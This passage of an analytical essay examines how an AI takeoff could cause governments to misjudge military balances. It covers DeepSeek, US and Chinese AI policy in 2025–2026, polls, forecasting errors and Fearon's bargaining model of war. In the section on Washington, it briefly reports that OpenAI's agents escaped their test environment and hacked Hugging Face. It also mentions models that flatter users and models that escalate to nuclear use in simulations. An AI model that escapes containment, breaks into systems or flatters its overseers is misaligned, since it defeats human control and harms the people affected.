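He based his belief that procurement would stay slow on conversations with people in Washington, but the record of the F-35 and Replicator supports it. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from an American group concerned with technological competition, similarly claims that a force able to change its methods overnight would crush one stuck in a multi-year procurement cycle.

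The $10 billion figure is much less well supported. Davidson did not derive it, and the newcomer would have delays of its own. If the newcomer needed a year to test and build its weapons, they would be 30 ordinary years behind the latest research, so its lead over the military would be 60 years instead of 90. Old weapons can also stay dangerous. The United States first deployed the Minuteman III missile in 1970, and it can still destroy a city. A company that could beat every tank and aircraft in a foreign country would still have to deal with that country's nuclear weapons. A clique seizing power at home might not have to, because a government can hardly use nuclear weapons against its own capital.

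Even if the true figure is many times higher, Davidson's argument matters for misjudgment because people usually judge military strength by counting forces and budgets. Anyone who relied on those counts would underrate a programme that cost one percent of the American defence budget. Someone who watched only the laboratories could make the opposite mistake and credit a rival with weapons that its factories could not yet make, as many Americans did after Sputnik. Both errors get larger when research is fast and production is slow. The conclusion that beliefs would trail reality is therefore incomplete, since some people would overestimate what their rivals could do.

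### AI that helps officials understand

Governments keep to human timetables even in emergencies. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held its key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the main trial results came out. One possible reason is that it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. According to Rodriguez's summary of their interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expected doctrine, testing and bureaucracy to take far longer to change than technology, especially where a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation.

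AI could speed up understanding as well as research by reading every intelligence report, explaining a new sensor to a minister in plain language and simulating a thousand battles. But some delays would remain. Suppose the army's three-year delay consists of two years of analysis and drafting and one year of meetings, exercises and votes. If AI cut the first two years to nothing, doctrine would still be one year behind. At a tenfold pace, that equals 10 ordinary years instead of 30, which is still more than three times the three-year gap at the ordinary pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help a great deal, but still expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to set a limit.

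Beliefs can change faster than doctrine. A president who trusted the AI system that briefed her might revise her view of a rival in an afternoon, even if the system was wrong. She can ask physicists to check its account of how a weapon works, but she cannot check its estimate of who would win a war. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. If they are right, AI would help officials more with understanding what a technology can do than with predicting what rivals will do.

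Officials could rely on such a system wrongly in several ways. The joint essay in Asterisk warns that AI may do well on average and still fail, in the worst cases, more badly than any person would. A minister who had received fifty good briefings would be poorly prepared for a fifty-first that was badly wrong. Some models also tend to flatter their users, which is a bad trait in an adviser to officials who, in Friedman's surveys, already overestimated the probability of whatever the question proposed. A mistaken system might also be hard to argue with, since Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

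There is little evidence on AI advice in a nuclear crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time in simulated international crises. The models chose the moves themselves, with no lives at stake and no officials taking their advice. The result is a reason to test AI advisers for a bias towards escalation, but it is little evidence of how a cabinet with an AI adviser would behave.

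AI help gives us good reason to expect a shorter delay in understanding, but not one ten times shorter, because people would still have to decide what to believe and persuade each other of it.

### How much warning the past gives

Strictly speaking, past experience offers little guidance, because nobody has lived through a tenfold acceleration of science. Institutions also learn mostly by trial and error. The British army came to appreciate the machine gun through years of using it, but in a takeoff, a weapon might be obsolete by the time an army had learned as much about it.

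But the public has far more warning of a takeoff than it had of the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project was secret, whereas AI companies openly say they plan to automate their own research. Some outsiders have also forecast the technology well. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the essay *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of what comes next, called his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They added that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he had conceded this.

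Other forecasts have failed in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show that the profession is projected to grow for decades, but not because radiologists have an identified skill at which they still beat the software. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say has not happened, while few expected so many users to treat chatbots as companions.

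These are only a few examples, which Narayanan and Kapoor picked to support their own view, but they fit the military cases. People who knew quite accurately what a machine gun could do were wrong about how it would affect a war. A leader who reads the public record carefully can probably learn roughly what AI will soon be able to do, but she will learn much less about who could then defeat whom.

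Leaders can also draw general lessons from history, but these lessons conflict. The V-2 suggests that a government should take scattered reports of a new weapon seriously, while the missile gap suggests that it should doubt them. A leader who knew both cases would still have to work out which one her own situation resembled.

### Secrets and small leads

Cotton-Barratt argued that faster technological change will probably give states more private information and make that information more valuable. A research secret that lasts six months is worth six months of progress at the ordinary pace, but five years of ordinary progress if research moves ten times as fast. The owner may also have no safe way to reveal the secret.

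Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even in a gradual takeoff with many competitors, a secret lead could also give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on everyone else. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. A lead of 3 years should therefore be enough if progress became 10 times faster, and a lead of about 4 months if it became 100 times faster. He put the chance that one AI project would gain such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

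The leading project could use everyone's published discoveries and keep its own secret, so it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and espionage to speed up nearly as much as research, because people would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

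One of his figures is wrong. He imagined a one-year lead that narrowed to six months, and compared it to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months corresponds to 5 to 50 years. That lead would reach his thirty-year threshold only if progress sped up at least sixtyfold.

Around January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew a more important step in his argument. He had assumed that a project could stay the same number of years ahead while everyone's research sped up. Suppose the leader has 300 discoveries that the second project lacks, and the second project gains 100 a year, so the lead is three years. If the second project starts gaining 1,000 a year, the same 300 discoveries are a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

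Kokotajlo illustrated the mistake with two cars that speed up one after the other as they join a motorway. If each car relies on its own engine, the second stays three seconds behind the first. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind represents published research. If a project got 90 percent of its new ideas from published research, its lead in time would shrink dramatically, even as its stock of secrets grew a little.

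He gave up his reason for expecting a lead to last, but he kept other parts of the argument. He still thought that a lead of a few months to three years would probably be decisive in a takeoff, and that such leads were common in technology. He also thought that one company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably be enough.

This correction matters for anyone tempted to panic about a rival six months ahead. In the example, 300 discoveries represent three years of progress at the pre-takeoff rate, whether they are made before or after the takeoff. A tenfold speed-up does not by itself make them decisive. For them to be decisive, the leader would have to do a large share of the world's research itself and keep the results secret.

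The same secrecy would mislead everyone else. Leads stay short while most progress is public, because rivals can follow it. If more of it happens in secret, leads can lengthen, and outsiders lose the evidence they would need to notice. Both camps in the joint essay agreed that rapid, secret AI progress would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would go very far. Secrecy can also mislead the AI's owner. Sullivan observed that classification keeps independent experts from checking whether military AI works as its users think it does.

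A takeoff might not be secretive. China's progress towards DeepSeek's R1 was visible in publications and patents, and companies that need customers have to show them something. The premise of secrecy is a reasonable guess about how companies and governments would behave under pressure, but it has less support than the claim that institutions are slow.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The conclusion that misjudgment would get worse depends mainly on technology speeding up more than understanding does. If both became ten times faster, leaders need not be any more mistaken than they are now, even without precedents and with plenty of secrets. But they would fall further behind if only technology sped up, even if every laboratory published everything. The lack of precedents and more private information would make the errors larger, especially errors about who could defeat whom, but the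 argument could hold without either.

The two most important premises are that people and institutions adapt slowly and that faster research would quickly change what armed forces can do. The first has better evidence. The second is doubtful, though it looks likely for cyber operations and intelligence analysis. Weapons that need new factories could take years to build, and leaders could use that time to correct their beliefs, unless a rival had learned to build much faster than they thought possible.

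## What governments and the public believed about AI in 2025 and 2026

How well leaders would understand an AI takeoff depends partly on what they believed as it approached. The evidence of what governments believed in 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from speeches, interviews and announcements, which politicians prepare for an audience. A president who says he has no worries may mean it, or he may want to reassure investors. Polls and forecasts are easier to check, but the people who answer them don't make military decisions.

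### DeepSeek

The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and many American officials expected this to keep Chinese companies well behind. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and anyone could download it for free. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

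DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published a technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. That month Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told ABC News that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in six months. He named DeepSeek as an example. By then an official could have learned of DeepSeek's progress from television, which makes the American assumption that China could not compete harder to excuse.

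The assumption had some basis. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first version of the American rules. The controls did make the work harder, but less so than officials had believed.

Some commentators then made the opposite mistake. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said in its report that this covered the final training run but not earlier research and experiments. Many people nevertheless compared the figure with the entire budgets of American laboratories and concluded that those laboratories had been wasting billions. Amodei replied within days that V3 was roughly as cheap as expected, given the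 steady fall in costs. He was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so he had a reason to play down the achievement, but the distinction between one training run and a research programme is correct.

### Uncertain officials

A year after R1, OpenAI published *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which reported what security experts had told its staff about AI. The paper's acknowledgements list eighteen people who spoke to them. Most were former officials, such as the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, and none was a serving minister, legislator or general. Four worked at the Los Alamos or Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories, and one was OpenAI's chief economist.

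Nobody in the group was confident that they could predict the future or knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers. Others said that civilian and military leaders' understanding of AI was uneven. One unnamed expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, leaders have read the briefings but have not used the technology enough to act on what they read.

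The interviews are useful evidence of how experienced insiders see their colleagues, but they don't show how common any view was, because the paper gives themes and quotations rather than counts. OpenAI also sells AI to governments, and several interviewees recommended closer cooperation with technology companies.

Pruet and colleagues worried that governments would put off expensive changes as premature while scientists couldn't say whether AI would soon produce discoveries that defeat existing defences. They thought this might have created "a period of false stability". As an example rather than a forecast, they supposed that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. The field would then make a century of ordinary progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. They also argued that the dispute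 about when much more capable AI will arrive had narrowed to a choice between about two years and about ten, and that both are short for a defence institution. This overstates the agreement, since some of the researchers they cite doubt that such AI is coming at all.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argued that the United States could not stay secure on its present course, because planners had designed its defence programme before almost anyone foresaw capable AI. They reported that in dozens of conversations with security leaders, they were repeatedly asked what to do about the threats, about which much had already been written. The leaders who asked this seem to have accepted that AI mattered, which is some evidence against the idea that American officials simply dismissed it. Pruet had also helped to write an earlier paper about the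 nuclear weapons laboratories, which was more alarmed in tone, so the two papers are not independent.

The three authors tried to show how badly a sensible analyst of 2010 or 2015 would have done:

- Between 1994 and 2016 the accuracy of predictions for the hardest protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved would have arrived in the 2070s.
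- An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. That is about 15.5 doublings, or 23 years of improvement in hardware alone if computers double in speed every 18 months.
- AI predicted nearly 400,000 new stable materials, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. At the old rate this would have taken 160 years.

These are real examples of forecasts that a new method made obsolete, but Generous and colleagues chose them from fields in which AI had done well. The third example is also disputed. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predicted materials in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warned that another country would keep such a breakthrough secret.

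In a 2025 speech, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that when the European Union negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." She now expected it in 2026. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), estimated that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. The two forecasts may not conflict, because approaching human reasoning is a lower bar than matching people at most cognitive work.

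The source of von der Leyen's claim matters more than the date. When the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and others asked for the evidence, the Commission cited, among other evidence, statements by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. A group of scientists asked her to withdraw the claim. Negele and colleagues found that Europe had limited strategic awareness of progress at the leading laboratories. A government that cannot check companies' claims itself will tend to believe or disbelieve them without learning much about whether they are true.

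### Washington in the autumn of 2026

Warnings from inside the industry multiplied in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the journalists Sanger and Volz, more than 1,300 computer scientists then signed a letter asking the industry to slow down and the government to intervene, modelled on Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned publicly and accused both leading laboratories of claiming to be concerned while speeding ahead. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent. On 12 September Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him.

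A reporter had asked Trump two days earlier whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win at AI.

Some people around Trump took the same view. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, described Coxon's warnings as a coordinated media operation to frighten the public into accepting regulation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the alarm. Other officials wanted to do more about safety but, former colleagues said, did not want to cross the president. Michael Garcia, who had left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, described "a fear of getting ahead of the president" and said technology executives would call Trump to block policies they disliked. His account suggests that officials who saw a danger kept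 quiet, and that the government as a whole may have acted on less than its members understood.

Lawmakers and aides in both parties told Sanger and Volz that until that month they had mostly thought of AI in terms of voters' dislike of new data centres. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who sits on several subcommittees that deal with AI, said the speed of change made it hard for members to keep up. By November a few members wanted much stronger action. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. These are individual remarks, and members who speak publicly about AI are probably better informed about it than most of their colleagues.

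The administration did take some steps, nearly all of them voluntary. An executive order early in the summer invited laboratories to submit new models, except open-source ones, for a 30-day safety review. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes this as a partnership in which intelligence agencies screen models before release. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

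In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. According to iDNES.cz, its main job is to coordinate the federal government so that America keeps leading the world. When he announced it, Trump said that many people expect AI to affect humanity more than the industrial revolution did.

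The AI accord began to get deadlines in December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House also repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This is an official judgment about the strategic implications of a technology in a field where automated research should bring results early. Outsiders can't easily check it, and the words "immediate" and "widespread" leave room for a slower threat or one that affects only a few systems.

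### China and the idea of a race

Trump's answer about extinction depended on a belief about China. He said the United States was ahead "by a pretty good period" and had to win. The belief that there is a race combines three independent claims: China is trying to reach superintelligence first, it might succeed, and finishing second would be disastrous.

In 2017, China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and he called for self-reliance in chips and software. That August, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These documents are mostly about using AI in industry, science, public services and government,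 and contain very little about building a superintelligence before anyone else.

When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he proposed closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Diario Correo's *APEC 2026* (2026), which cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A leader whose country was behind in AI might say the same to slow his rival down, and a state with a secret superintelligence project would be unlikely to announce it. The public record is consistent with a Chinese government that expects the adoption of AI to matter enormously, but it doesn't rule out such a project.

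Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence was much weaker than talk of a race implied, and that such talk served companies that wanted to avoid regulation. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data while American ones could not rely on fair use, an exception in copyright law. It also asked for relief from state regulation of AI. The administration titled its July 2025 AI policy *Winning the Race*.

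OpenAI's submission shows that the company used the argument when it was useful, but not that the company created the belief. American officials had been restricting chip sales to China since 2022 for their own reasons, and DeepSeek's R1 gave them fresh evidence of competition. By September 2026 the heads of the two leading laboratories were asking for a slowdown, but Trump still wanted to win. By then Sacks suspected the companies' critics and employees of exaggerating danger to bring about regulation, so people on both sides were accusing others of overstating a threat for gain.

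In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, who said this could matter if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves, as OpenAI's had broken into other sites. He said it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. Stephen Wu, an investor, pointed out that much depends on how the text defines an incident and who responds on each side.

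Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that he told a New York audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences. It also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

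Reports of the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen differ in emphasis. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) led with the disagreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails. Trump could accept a few bilateral rules and still reject global ones, but BigGo Finance is a minor outlet and its report deserves caution. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that new American restrictions on AI chips overshadowed the meeting. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

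Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a treaty on AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also suggested that Trump felt free to allow talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If so, a second shock like DeepSeek's could end both his confidence and the talks.

### The public

Many American adults were worried about AI before the incidents of 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half said they were more concerned, and 10 percent said they were more excited. These answers don't show what concerned people, which could be anything from cheating at school to extinction.

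More specific questions produced different majorities:

| Subject | Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025, 4,446 adults | Were they concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% concerned |
| Safety | Gallup and SCSP, April and May 2025, 3,128 adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
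| Military use | Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025, same survey | Should the government ever use AI to choose the target of a military strike? | 48% never, 24% yes, the rest unsure |

The answers on safety, at almost nine to one, may overstate support for slowing down, because Gallup's question combined safety with data security, which nearly everyone favours, and did not mention China. A question that presented the choice as Trump does, between fewer rules and second place, might well have had a closer result. The military question was about ethics, since it asked what the government should do. The polls therefore provide almost no evidence on whether people expect AI to change who could win a war, which is the belief that matters most for misjudgment.

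By late 2026 AI had become a political liability. Sanger and Volz found that opposition to data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaign. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that voters made clear in the elections that they viewed the technology unfavourably. Trump had already ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and in late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would also mandate the term. The new name was meant to improve AI's image, so his use of it is poor evidence that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence.

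People can dislike a technology and still underestimate how quickly it will improve. When forecasters and members of the public predicted AI progress, the public was among the groups whose predictions fell furthest below the actual results.

### The experts

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and members of the public to predict AI progress. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benjamin Todd, who sat on the panel, scored many of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and included his own mistakes.

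| What they predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most of the panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
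| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, still unconfirmed |

Company leaders were the only group that Todd found mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He estimated that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. This weakens the case for officials discounting whatever the companies say. But von der Leyen's critics still had a point, because an accurate forecast from someone selling a product is no reason to trust the next one without checking.

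The errors in the table are less independent than they look, because a single wrong guess about the trend would make all the forecasts too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable forecast that failed. He also admitted to misreading the tests. A rise in score from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, but he had expected the equivalent step to be more like 10 to 12 percent. This was a misperception, because he could have corrected it using the scores available in 2025, and it closely resembles exponential growth bias.

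Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by then, though they were wrong about how well it would do on tests. The economic forecast was easy to get right, however, because they were predicting little change over only eighteen months.

Expert opinion has also moved in both directions. *AI 2027* moved its forecasts later at the end of December 2025, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The revised model put superintelligence in 2034, and Kokotajlo gave "around 2030" as his own estimate, because progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Eleven months later he wrote that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board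 member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

The main reason was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured this pace by scores on well-specified tests. If it continued, an army with a three-year delay would fall behind by six years of progress at the earlier pace, rather than the 30 years that a tenfold speed-up would imply.

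Outsiders could not check the finding, because Anthropic removed the most important data as proprietary. METR also depends on the company for access. It takes no money from AI laboratories, but one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. OpenAI soon published more detailed data about its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress on a similar measure. Both results may be right, since they concern different companies, but together they are weak evidence for moving a forecast by several years.

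In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the revisions, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with their direction and put the chance of AI that could fully automate its own research in 2027 at somewhat under half. But he worried that some people were overreacting, and thought many of them were catching up on evidence that the laboratories had published months earlier. If he is right, the experts had their own institutional lag, and the METR report prompted them to change their minds more than it gave them new evidence for doing so.

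The alarmed researchers belong to a small community (Christiano and Cotra, for example, are married), and even within it most people expected the gravest dangers to be years away. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and worries more about a few organisations controlling everyone's information. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separated the alarmed view into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. METR's evidence bears on the first claim, and bears least on the third, which is the one a defence minister mostly needs to know about.

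By November, unease had spread well beyond this circle. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in the military outlet Defense One, Croxton (2026) wrote that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

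### Was the restraint a mistake?

Critics of the American government's light approach tend to assume that its leaders did not understand AI's strategic implications. Much of the evidence is consistent with this, including a president who said he had no concerns, a Congress occupied with data centres, and the belief gap that OpenAI's interviewees described. Sanger and Volz contrasted the government's approach with that of Vice President Dick Cheney, who held after the 11 September 2001 attacks that the government had to act even on a 1 percent risk of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon.

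But someone could accept the warnings and still decide that slowing down was worse. Suppose that racing ahead carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that slowing down cuts this to 5 percent but raises the chance that China comes to dominate from 10 to 40 percent. Slowing down then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises the risk of Chinese dominance by 30, so it is the better choice only if catastrophe would be more than six times as bad. Many people would say that extinction is far worse than that. Others doubt that the risk is anywhere near 10 percent, or that an American slowdown would reduce it if China carried on. People disagree here about both values and facts, and a leader who shares these doubts isn't necessarily ignorant.

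Trump's own words fit this defence badly, because he said that he had no concerns about the risk of extinction, not that it was worth running. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median AI researcher in surveys by AI Impacts put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10 percent. The medians in the 2023 survey were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Such numbers are guesses, and LeCun and others reject them, so a leader could reasonably settle on a much lower figure. But experts disagreed too much in September 2026 for a leader to be justified in having no concern at all. If Trump meant what he said, he misperceived the risk, though he may only have been trying to end a reporter's question.

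Trump also maintains that nobody can slow AI down, according to iDNES.cz. But within days of his remarks about extinction, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they favoured a slower pace, which is some evidence that the United States could slow its own companies.

It is much less certain that China would follow, and the case for restraint depends more on that than on any estimate of the risk of extinction. In the example, if China slowed down too and its chance of dominating stayed at 10 percent, slowing down would reduce the risk of extinction without making Chinese dominance more likely. Xi's proposal in Shenzhen could have been sincere or a manoeuvre. The planned exchange on testing models gave Washington a way to start finding out without giving up much.

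## How misjudgment can lead to war

Governments often misjudge each other's strength, but they usually settle their disputes without war because fighting is expensive. A wrong belief about a rival's technology therefore leads to war only under certain conditions. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out what became the standard model of those conditions.

### When no settlement suits both sides

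War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree in advance to the outcome the war would have produced. Fearon pointed out that an explanation of a war has to show both why a government expected to gain from fighting and why it could not get the same gain by bargaining.

Suppose countries A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. The winner of a war would take all of it, and the war would cost each side 0.1. If both put A's chance of winning at 0.55, A expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from fighting and B expects 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. Any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 leaves both better off than a war would. The width of this range, 0.2, is the sum of the two sides' costs.

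Now suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, while B puts A's chance at only 0.4. A will not accept less than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, so it will offer A at most 0.5. No division satisfies both. In general, no settlement exists when the gap between the two estimates of A's chance exceeds the combined costs of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2.

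This is a case of mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. Here, A's 70 percent and B's 60 percent add up to 130. Mutual optimism doesn't require both sides to expect victory. Estimates of 45 and 65 percent would also qualify, but they exceed 100 percent by only 10 points, which is too little to rule out a deal when the combined costs of war are 20 points.

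The more damage a war would do, the more two sides can disagree about their odds of winning and still reach a settlement. If war did 0.5 of damage to each side, no disagreement could rule out a settlement, which is roughly the position of two countries that can destroy each other's cities. A leader who thought AI would let her disarm her rival would expect better odds and much less damage to her own country. A mistake about one technology can therefore distort both of the estimates that peace depends on.

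Fearon gave three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win a war. Nationalism or other emotions may bias them, one may have private information, or their analysts may reach different conclusions about the effects of new weapons and tactics because the question is so complicated. He found the third explanation entirely plausible but set it aside because he was asking how perfectly rational states could end up at war. Most misjudgments of new technology fall under this third explanation, as when European officers drew different lessons from Port Arthur.

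### Why the two sides can't compare notes

The Russo-Japanese War, which included the siege of Port Arthur, was partly a result of mutual optimism. On 4 February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff estimated that Japan had about a 50 percent chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. If "almost certainly" meant 90 percent, the two sides' estimated chances of winning added up to 140 percent, when they should total at most 100. Russia's 1903 proposals to Japan had offered no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria, largely because Russia did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

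Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved in the previous ten years. Fearon argued that Japan could not use this knowledge to get a better deal, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. The Russians were still partly to blame for misjudging Japan's strength. According to a historian Fearon quoted, many of them held the Japanese army in contempt, which suggests that they had not tried hard to assess it.

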